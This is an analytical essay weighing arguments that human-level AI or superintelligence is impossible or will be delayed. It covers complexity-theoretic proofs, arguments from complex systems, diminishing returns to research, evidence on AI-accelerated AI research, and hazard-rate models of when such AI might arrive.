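The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. If 4 of 64 possible behaviours are human-like, this probability is 4/64, or 6.25%. The last term, ε(n), is the margin by which the program has to beat chance. It can be very small, as long as it stays above 1/n^d for some fixed number *d* when situations are long. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability that meets the same condition.

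These terms are generous because her data contain no errors, she may use any present or future learning method, and a suitable program exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that Dr. Ingenia's task is still intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*². When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly, while a method that needs 2^*n* steps would take about 10^30 steps. Dr. Ingenia's task is "NP-hard", and nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, though nobody has proved it.

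The proof connects her task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, whose intractability follows from a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. In that problem, a solver receives pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. The solver is promised that either a short, fast program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss, and must determine which is true.

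If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, run her method on the pairs, and test the resulting program on new pairs. If the program did better than chance, she would know that a perfect program existed. If her method kept failing to produce such a program after many attempts, she could be almost certain that no perfect program existed. She would have solved an intractable problem quickly, so she can't have a fast learning method.

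Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and that whatever companies build in the meantime will be at best a "decoy".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof uses D in two senses. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, because the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance might follow any such distribution. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution. Showing that no fast method can learn human behaviour would take a separate argument, which the paper presenting the proof doesn't contain.

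Human behaviour is highly structured. People playing chess follow the rules, for instance, which excludes most sequences of moves before any learning begins. Some patterns are unlearnable. No realistic number of examples would be enough to learn a cryptographic hash function, for example, because it is designed to scramble its input beyond recognition, but nobody has shown that people behave like hash functions.

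Guerzhoy tests the proof on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels on ImageNet photographs". Every step still holds, so learning to label the photographs should be intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning implies that it should be intractable to learn whether a picture is darker or lighter than mid-grey, which is trivial.

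The proof would be hard to repair. Its defenders could try to show that human behaviour in particular is unlearnable, but they would need a precise mathematical definition of it, which nobody has. They could instead look for some part of human behaviour that is unpredictable, such as encrypting messages with a secret random key. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted messages without the key, but neither could another person, so this is not an obstacle to human-level AI.

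A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The 2012 network had a design that suited images, and some other design might suit human behaviour. The Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, theorises that learning often succeeds because the functions worth learning are built from simple parts and the geometry of the learning problem lets simple algorithms find good solutions. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved the search for the right design for human-level AI hopeless, not that anyone will find it.

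Children's learning is a further difficulty for the theorem. Children learn to behave like humans from a limited number of examples, which they couldn't do if the theorem covered every way of learning human behaviour. If the reply is that evolution prepared their brains to learn this way, then that preparation is an inductive bias, and at least one bias that makes such learning possible exists.

The theorem would also rule out things that computers already do, because it counts a program as a success if it does only slightly better than chance. A language model predicting the next word of human writing chooses among tens of thousands of options and is right far more often than a random guess would be. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that current systems don't match human behaviour even approximately, and that rigorous tests expose the difference. Such tests do find mistakes that no person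 would make, but a system that makes them can still beat chance by a wide margin.

If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would be a barrier to one technique, imitating people from examples of what they do. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Dr. Ingenia any method, but give her only examples of behaviour to work with. A brain scan contains other information, so emulation would still be possible in principle. So would systems that learn from the results of their own actions, as AlphaZero did. Intractability also concerns how fast the required computation grows as situations get longer. It doesn't establish how much computation is required at the length a human-level system would need.

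### Systems too complex to model

The most sweeping argument would block both emulation and machine learning. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, made it in a 2022 book. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, boils the book down to four lines:

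1. To build human-level AI, people must emulate in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence.
2. That system is complex and dynamic.
3. Nobody can model complex systems mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate them.
4. So computers can never have human-level intelligence.

The weather, an economy and a living body are complex in the sense used here. Their parts and boundaries keep changing, a constant supply of energy keeps them from settling down, and tiny disturbances can have large effects. A mechanical clock is only complicated. It may have hundreds of parts, but the parts and their jobs stay the same, and an engineer can write equations for them.

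In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) put the most weight on another property, which they call non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round, a fair coin multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over many players, money grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average holding is about 130 times the starting stake because a few players win enormous amounts, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about half a percent of the stake left.

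A machine learning system that makes few errors on its training examples is guaranteed to keep making few errors only if new cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith think human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data don't capture. If so, no training set could be adequate.

They accept that a computer could simulate a brain given the right equations and the exact starting state, and they don't claim that the mind is non-physical. But they argue that no one could ever obtain those equations or that state, because a brain contains roughly 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its environment.

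This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle, but a practical emulation would use a coarser description. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment. The original brain can't either, and a simulation that handled surprises as well as the original would already be human-level AI.

In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) makes a similar point by asking whether people really cope with complex events such as hurricanes and stock market crashes. To the extent that they do, they rely on rough and often faulty approximations, and computer models are arguably their best tools for dealing with hurricanes. Machines can use rough models too, and if such models aren't good enough for coping, then people can't cope either and human-level AI doesn't need to.

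Simon also distinguishes copying a particular system from making a new one of the same type. Meteorologists may never build a model that predicts to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Someone who hoped to survive death as an upload might need a precise copy of their own mind. To build human-level AI, engineers need only make a system with human-level intelligence, which might not have to be as complex as a human. Even if it did, digital systems can also be complex. Simon points out that a neural network's parameters change throughout training, and that the training process is non-ergodic and sometimes close to chaotic.

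Saba (2022), in a review that shares the book's title, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, is far more sympathetic. He calls the book perhaps the strongest case ever made against human-level AI, but objects that mathematicians might discover the mathematics that complex systems require, and that engineers can build things they can't model. For example, an ordinary computer can run a program that rewrites itself as it runs, even though mathematics may not be able to predict the program's behavior. *Your Book Review* makes the second point too, but as a warning that people might build very complex AI and then be unable to guarantee that it is safe.

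Whether this would be a lasting barrier or only a delay depends on whether people can develop the necessary mathematics. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the obstacles would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. That might take centuries, which would still be a delay. Landgrebe and Smith now say they don't think the human mind can create such mathematics. If they are right, the barrier would last, but their claim is a prediction about what mathematicians will discover, and it doesn't follow from anything in ergodic theory.

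The existence of brains also counts against the argument. Evolution produced them without modelling anything, so an intelligent system can be made without first having a mathematical model of it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that computers differ from brains because they run algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model. A trained neural network does implement a mathematical model, but the training process finds that model, so nobody has to write it down in advance. The argument therefore depends on their claim that training can never find a model good enough for an open-ended world.

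Landgrebe and Smith have a poor record of predicting the limits of machine dialogue. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) argued that for mathematical reasons nobody could program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality, and that machine learning could not be extended to cope with it. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject. They still make mistakes that people don't, so the prediction could still be right if "full generality" means matching people in every possible conversation. But the paper's reason was that dialogue keeps creating new contexts, which should have caused trouble long before machines reached that level. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to be unable to cope with word sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long exchange with a chatbot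 contains such sequences.

In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) made a weaker, more plausible version of their claim, that machines can at best partially emulate the mind, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. They may be right, but forecasts are useful despite leaving out nearly everything about the atmosphere. A partial emulation of the mind might also be enough for human-level AI, and their argument doesn't establish how complete it would have to be. They also criticise the tests that AI companies use to measure progress, though they acknowledge that a flawed test doesn't show that the ability is absent.

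If the whole argument were sound, no computer would reach the human level by any route, so AI designs and brain emulation would both fail for the same reason. Someone who gives the argument a 5% chance of being right should put at least 5% on "never", unless they expect people to build intelligence out of something other than computers. Simon suggests one candidate, neural organoids, which are programmable assemblies of living brain cells.

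### Language models as a dead end

Many AI researchers who reject all these proofs still think that present methods won't reach the human level. The best-known are Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Both still held this view in 2026. LeCun argues that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that a small child or even a cat has, and he wants to build systems that learn to predict that world from video and other sensory data. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Sceptics on internet forums often make similar arguments, saying that human-level AI needs several fundamental discoveries that could easily take decades.

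Sceptics usually argue that today's systems lack some ability that more data and computing power won't supply, so researchers need a new idea. The dispute is mostly over whether more data and computing power would be enough. Later systems have often gained abilities that sceptics had said were missing. In 2025 some sceptics pointed to visual puzzles that were easy for people and nearly impossible for language models, but later models did far better on such puzzles. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* cites older predictions, also wrong, that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go. But these errors don't show that scaling up present methods will provide every missing ability.

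Even if LeCun and Marcus are right, human-level AI would only be delayed. Both propose other ways to build it, and the human brain shows that at least one design works. The dead end would become a lasting barrier only if nobody ever found the missing idea, and that claim needs a separate argument.

Ruling out one route to human-level AI makes "never" somewhat more likely. Suppose someone gives a 45% chance to language models reaching the human level, 50% to another approach getting there later, and 5% to "never". If they then learn for certain that language models are a dead end, the other two probabilities must be scaled up to total 100%. The chance of another approach succeeding later rises from 50% to about 91%, and the chance of "never" rises from 5% to about 9%. The chance of "never" would rise more if language models had failed for a reason that also applied to the other approaches.

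## Whether progress could stop near the human level

AI might match people at nearly everything and then barely improve, however long anyone worked on it. The last two steps of Chalmers's argument rule this out, absent defeaters. The first, which he calls the extension premise, goes from human-level AI to AI that surpasses every person. The second, the amplification premise, goes from there to superintelligence.

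### From one generation to the next

The extension premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it makes more intelligent ones. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution seem extendible. People can improve almost any program, and a better algorithm or more training usually improves a learning system. Emulation probably isn't extendible, but emulated researchers could look for a method that is.

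The amplification premise is a stricter version of Good's argument. If the first AI to surpass every person is δ times as intelligent as its makers, and each AI can build another that exceeds it by the same ratio, then intelligence grows by a factor of δ each generation. Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. Reaching it would take log_δ(100) generations, rounded up, which is 49 if each system is 10% more intelligent than its maker.

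This assumes that a more intelligent designer is better at designing intelligent systems by at least the same proportion. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. To support it, he compares the computer pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their abilities was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

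The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this example weak. It comes from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries were also more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater design ability. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only until superintelligence arrives, not forever, but Turing's success is still weak evidence for 49 improvements in a row.

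### Room above the human level

Progress would have to stop near the human level if nothing could be much more intelligent than a person. Gloor argues that such a limit would be a remarkable coincidence, because evolution selected for reproductive success rather than maximum intelligence. Brains use a lot of energy, and bigger heads would have made childbirth deadlier. Evolution also works by small changes to existing bodies, so it can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, even if a very different design would be far better.

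Engineers don't face most of these limits. Gloor points out that signals travel millions of times faster in computer hardware than in brains, and that a computer can be as big as a warehouse. People can also copy software hundreds of times and edit each copy to see what works best. He compares intelligence with speed. The fastest bird, the peregrine falcon, reaches 240 miles per hour, but rockets have exceeded 36,000, because engineers could design directly for speed and use materials that evolution couldn't.

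Vinding replies that computers already have these advantages, which have produced steady progress rather than a sudden leap. That is a reason to expect superintelligence to take longer, but steady progress could still produce it.

Vinding also doubts that there is much room to improve on the best human performance, and uses chess ratings as an example. A beginner has a rating of about 800, the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3600. Carlsen is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner's level. Vinding suspects that people are similarly close to the limit in many other complex tasks, especially ones they evolved to do well, such as dealing with other people.

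But the remaining gap is bigger than it looks. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 3600 would score about 98% against Carlsen, winning almost every game. Chess also has fixed rules and a best possible result, which limit how good anyone can be at it. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on science or engineering. Such limits would make superintelligence impossible only if people were already near them in many of the domains that matter, and it would be surprising if people were near them in virtually every domain.

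### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is willing to assume that AI will approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that it will then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that defenders of this claim haven't given nearly enough evidence for such rapid growth, though he doesn't claim that it is physically impossible.

The growth would have to be very fast. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence increases a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The model assumes that each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier, and Bostrom cites the rapid improvement of computers under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort increased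 greatly, and that by 2014 chip designers needed about 18 times as much research as in 1971 to keep up the same rate of improvement.

He also warns against assuming that fast growth will last. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected instead that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good objection to predictions of explosive growth, but it is consistent with superintelligence arriving in 350 years.

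Thorstad's point about ideas is more threatening. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. He adds that having AI do the research won't help for long, because the remaining ideas will still be harder to find.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table shows the result of that pattern and of others in which the gains shrink more slowly. Each starts at the human level, set to 1, with a first gain of 10%.

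| Size of each gain compared with the one before | Highest level ever reached | Generations needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | never |
| 90% | 2.7 | never |
| 98% | about 130 | 144 |
| 99% | about 17,000 | 65 |
| 100% (no decline) | no limit | 49 |

Thorstad says that even a small decline becomes very large over many cycles, and the table shows this. If each gain is a tenth smaller than the last, progress stops below three times the human level. But if each is only a hundredth smaller, AI passes 100 times the human level after 65 generations, instead of 49 with constant gains. Diminishing returns can therefore block superintelligence permanently or hardly delay it. Knowing that ideas generally get harder to find isn't enough to tell which will happen. Someone would need to measure the rate of decline in AI research itself.

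Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks mostly concerns speed. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Suppose that developing a new AI system takes 100 days, ten of which go to building and testing hardware that nobody can speed up. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, each new system would still take the same ten days. That delay wouldn't by itself limit how many systems people could build or how good the last one could be. A bottleneck would stop progress altogether only if some essential part of the process could never improve.

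A physical limit on AI could be permanent. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing more of them together makes chips overheat, and that chip factories now cost billions of dollars. Any way of improving AI will eventually meet limits like these, but these limits would block superintelligence only if they applied before AI got far beyond people. Chalmers accepts that physics limits intelligence but sees little reason to think human brains are close to the limit.

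Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

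How fast progress looks depends partly on the scale used to measure it. In chess, every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers points out that growth in intelligence can look explosive on one measure and modest on another. But the computing power required is the same whichever scale is used. If each step in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, and superintelligence is ten steps away, it will take ten billion times as much computing power as people use now. If computing power kept growing exponentially, this would only delay superintelligence, but if growth stopped early, it could be a lasting barrier.

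### Cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals

Vinding accepts that computers can far exceed people in cognitive ability, but denies that this would make them much better at achieving goals in general. Gloor defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but most of his evidence is about cognitive advantages, such as faster signals and fewer biases. Vinding thinks writers on superintelligence often switch between these two meanings of intelligence without noticing.

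He imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would be no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. They might improve these things sooner than they otherwise would have, but many machines already reach 15% to 40% of the greatest efficiency that physics allows, so nobody could double their efficiency more than a couple of times. He adds that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has slowed slightly. He also notes that long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons in the neocortex as people do. People built a civilization because they also had hands, speech and an upright walk, and later a huge number of tools.

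Vinding is right that the two abilities differ and that Gloor's definition can cause confusion. But Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, so a machine that far outperformed people in mathematics, law, engineering and persuasion would qualify even if it couldn't make a steam engine much more efficient. Vinding's objection therefore concerns how much and how fast superintelligence would change the world, and gives little reason to think nobody will ever build it.

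Chalmers raises a similar worry, the correlation obstacle, in which programming ability explodes but other valuable abilities don't. He answers that a better programmer can lack those abilities as long as it is better at building systems that have them. A program that couldn't run a power station might still write another program that could. This helps with skills that software can learn, but it doesn't speed up physical work such as mining, so part of Vinding's point about the economy still stands.

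Vinding also observes that people have long used their best computers to design better ones, and that this has never led to runaway growth. This shows that self-improvement doesn't have to be explosive. Whether it could become explosive depends on how much AI contributes to its own improvement, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model AI research as a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. They ask when this loop could accelerate progress by itself, with no increase in human researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it happens when

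(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they put the return to research at 1, meaning that 1% more effort eventually gives 1% better algorithms. Algorithms that are 1% better raise the index by about 0.065 points. To complete the loop, those 0.065 points have to increase research effort by at least 1%, so a whole point has to increase it by about 15%.

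They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study that year found that it made them less productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and sixteen successive 9% increases multiply productivity by about four. At that rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to only about 0.6% more improvement, so the loop doesn't sustain itself.

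This estimate is uncertain. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, in which case the true figure would be below 9%. The calculation also combines a staff survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with the index score of another. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each point would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

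Most of the other evidence comes from the companies that sell AI. Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. It also says that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but greater use doesn't show how much AI helps.

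METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These figures are also self-reported, but they don't come from one AI company's staff describing their own product.

Fast progress doesn't prove that the self-improvement loop has become self-sustaining, since companies have also been adding staff and chips very quickly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with another model. In that model, the loop can also become self-sustaining before anyone sees progress accelerate, and rising research difficulty can later end the acceleration.

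If the loop did become self-sustaining, it might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate on tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, than on all tasks. AI might then become far better than people at designing algorithms while remaining ordinary at work where success is hard to judge. Such an AI would not be superintelligent, because superintelligence requires being better than people in virtually all domains. But an AI that good at designing algorithms might discover how to learn the other skills too, so the limit could well be temporary.

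A loop that stayed below the threshold would not make progress stop either. Suppose AI improves at first by 10% a year with a fixed number of researchers and chips, and has to become 100 times better to count as superintelligent. Exactly at the threshold, AI would keep improving by 10% a year and become superintelligent in about 48 years. If instead each 1% improvement in AI raised the amount of progress per year by only 0.5%, its percentage growth rate would fall, but AI would still become 100 times better in about 180 years.

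That calculation assumes that better algorithms keep helping even if computing power stays the same, which may be false. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large systems much more than small ones. In the extreme case they describe, new algorithms stop helping once they need more hardware than is available, and AI can't improve further until people build more. If computing power then stopped growing permanently, AI could get stuck near the human level, even if it kept inventing better algorithms.

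## How a yearly chance adds up over time

One argument that superintelligence is inevitable doesn't depend on how anyone would build it. If there is some chance each year that it arrives, and that chance persists, it will eventually arrive. People have argued the same way about nuclear war. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye recalls that in 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called a nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". The decade passed without one, but that doesn't refute the general argument, which sets no date. Whether the argument works depends on how the yearly chance changes over time.

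### The formula

The yearly chance, or hazard rate, h(t) is the probability that AI arrives in year t, counting from now, if it has not arrived before. The arithmetic is the same for human-level AI and superintelligence, though the chances may differ.

If the yearly chance is 1%, there is a 99% chance of getting through one year without AI, a 0.99 × 0.99 = 98% chance of getting through two, and so on. There is a shortcut for long periods. Add up the yearly chances to get a total, H. The chance that AI still hasn't arrived is then about e^(−H), where e is roughly 2.718. This works because 1 − h is very close to e^(−h) when h is small, and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. For a chance that changes continuously, an integral replaces the sum:

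probability of never = exp(−∫h(t) dt), from now into the endless future.

The total H can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability. At a constant 1% a year, H reaches 1 after a century, which gives a 63% chance that AI has arrived by then, and 2 after two centuries, which gives an 87% chance. At a constant 0.1% a year, H reaches only 0.1 after a century, which gives about a 10% chance. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every 20 years, H for all time is 0.01 × 20 / ln 2, or about 0.29, so the chance that AI ever arrives is only 25%.

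The table adds two chances that also start at 1% but fall more slowly.

| Yearly chance | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Constant 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1/(100 + t), which falls to 0.5% after 100 years | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 100/(100 + t)², which falls to 0.25% after 100 years | 39% | 60% | 63% |
| 1%, halving every 20 years | 24% | 25% | 25% |

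Superintelligent AI is certain to arrive eventually only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. Any constant chance above zero meets this condition, however small, and so does a chance that falls to 0.1% and stays there. A chance that halves every 20 years never reaches zero, but it fails the condition, and superintelligent AI would still probably never arrive.

A falling chance can also add up to certainty if it falls slowly enough, as 1/(100 + t) does. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord) gives a real example, though it concerns AI systems failing at long tasks rather than AI arriving. The longer a system has kept going without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Suppose it completes one-hour tasks half the time. With a constant chance of failure, it would complete 0.1% of ten-hour tasks. With the falling chance that fits the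 data better, it would complete about 6%. But these chances still add up without limit, so the system is certain to fail if the task is long enough.

Nye rejects Snow's argument because it treats each year as a separate coin toss. He thinks nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been more likely in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. He also quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of war is 1% this year and people cut it to 80% of its previous value every year, the chance that war ever happens is only 5%, because 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05.

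The formula does not require the years to be independent, since h(t) is already the chance that AI arrives in year t given that it hasn't arrived earlier. If a failure or a frightening accident makes AI less likely the next year, h(t) falls. It is a mistake to assume that h(t) will stay at this year's value forever.

It is also a large assumption that civilization will last forever. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of ending for good each year. If the yearly chance of superintelligent AI is a constant 1%, the chance that AI arrives before civilization ends is about 91%, since 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91. If the yearly chance of AI is also 0.1%, that figure falls to 50%.

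### When the chance is constant but unknown

Nobody knows the true yearly chance. Suppose it never changes, and is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%. The average is 1.05% in the first year. After a century without AI, the average is only about 0.34%, because AI would probably have arrived by then if the chance were 2%. This drop is only in our estimate, not in the true chance. AI is still certain to arrive eventually, because it would under either chance.

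Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies the same idea to a whole range of possible chances. Tom Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and it concerns human-level AI. In his model, the average yearly chance after n years without success is

1/(N + n/v).

Here 1/N is the estimate for the first year of research, and v measures how firmly a person holds that estimate. A larger v makes the average fall more slowly. Davidson's best guess for N is about 300. With v = 1, the average starts at 1/300 and falls to 1/600 after 300 years of failure and 1/900 after 600. This gives a 50% chance that human-level AI takes more than 300 years and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000. With v = 0.5, those chances are 58% and 12%, and there is about a 1% chance that it takes more than 1.2 million years.

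All these probabilities eventually shrink towards zero. Davidson points out that such models imply human-level AI will arrive one day if people keep increasing their efforts, unless the models assign some probability to its being impossible. His central estimate starts with a 10% probability that it is impossible, so the chance that it ever arrives is at most 90%. If the yearly chance is constant, the probability that AI never arrives equals the probability that the yearly chance is exactly zero. Someone who raises their estimate of the yearly chance from 0.1% to 1% expects AI much sooner, but is no more confident that it will ever arrive.

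Growth in total research may be a better measure of effort than years. Davidson also considers a model in which each 1% increase in all the research ever done counts as one attempt. If the number of researchers stops growing, each attempt takes longer than the one before. After 100 years of steady work, adding 1% to the total takes one more year, but after 1,000 years it takes ten. In one version, the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, which leaves a 41% chance that human-level AI still hasn't arrived after 1.2 million years. The summed chance grows without limit, so eventual arrival is certain in this model, but it grows so slowly that a constant number of researchers is, in practice, close to a lasting barrier.

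### Reasons to expect the chance to persist

Three features of AI research could keep the yearly chance from fading: knowledge accumulates, many groups are trying, and the rewards for success last.

A failed attempt at human-level AI often produces better algorithms or tools that later researchers can use. Davidson's model doesn't account for this because it gives every attempt the same chance of success, an assumption he calls unrealistic. In the comments on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, one reader objected that there is no clear first attempt, let alone one whose chance of success is related to that of every later attempt. As a rough comparison from mathematics, Davidson cites a finding by the research group AI Impacts that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. At a constant rate,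 that would add up to about 44% in a century. He considers this his least informative comparison, though, because building AI may be nothing like proving a theorem.

If AI needs several discoveries, the yearly chance of building it can rise as knowledge accumulates. Suppose it needs two, and researchers have a 2% chance of making each one in any given year. The chance of making both in the first year is 0.04%. After a century without AI, they have probably made one, so the chance of completing the pair in the next year is almost 1.9%. When Davidson modelled several necessary steps whose difficulty was unknown, the yearly chance started very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined.

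The forum post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* put 3–10% on AGI arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% on the 45 years after that. Its author thought AGI would need several important ideas, some of which had to come before others, and describes these numbers as little more than guesses. The midpoints of the two ranges imply a yearly chance that rises from about 0.5% to about 1.3%. Accumulating knowledge mostly affects *when* AI arrives, and it affects *whether* AI ever arrives only if people can make the last missing discovery.

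The number of groups trying also matters. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a companion to Davidson's report, counted forty organisations researching human-level AI. If each had an independent 0.05% chance of success a year, their combined chance would be about 2% a year. If half of them gave up, the combined chance would fall to about 1%, so human-level AI would take longer but would still be certain to arrive if the others kept going. The chance would fall to zero only if something stopped every group. Some people conclude that, with so many groups trying, one will succeed unless there is a strong blocker. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* calls this "kind of true" but notes that it leaves open how much progress people will make.

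Lasting rewards are the best reason to expect people to keep trying to build superintelligent AI. As long as people expect advanced AI to bring wealth or power, somebody will have a motive to start again after a failure, so a permanent loss of interest is unlikely. But a reward doesn't make success possible. Alchemists had a strong motive to turn lead into gold, and people tried for centuries, but their chance of success was zero every year because no chemical process can do it.

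### Reasons to expect the chance to fall

The approaches most likely to work may run out. Gloor acknowledged in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that recent progress might come mostly from a few important but limited insights, and could slow once companies had used them to make the easy gains. Suppose there are only 20 promising approaches, each with an independent 2% chance of working, and researchers try one a year. The yearly chance of success is then 2% for 20 years and zero afterward, so the total chance is only 33%. If researchers instead kept finding one new approach every decade, each with the same 2% chance, they would be certain to succeed eventually. Running out of easy approaches therefore blocks AI if no more turn up, but only delays it if researchers keep finding new ones.

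Different attempts may also share the same flaw. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* argues that many new AI researchers work on scaling up or varying existing ideas, so adding more of them doesn't add many independent chances. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method everyone uses can never work, and that if it can, it has a 2% chance of succeeding each year. The chance of success in the first year is 1%. If that chance stayed constant, the chance of success within a century would be about 63%, but the correct figure is about 43%, and it can never rise above 50%. The shared flaw lowers the chance that AI *ever* arrives only if people never switch to a method without it. If they do switch, the flaw only delays AI.

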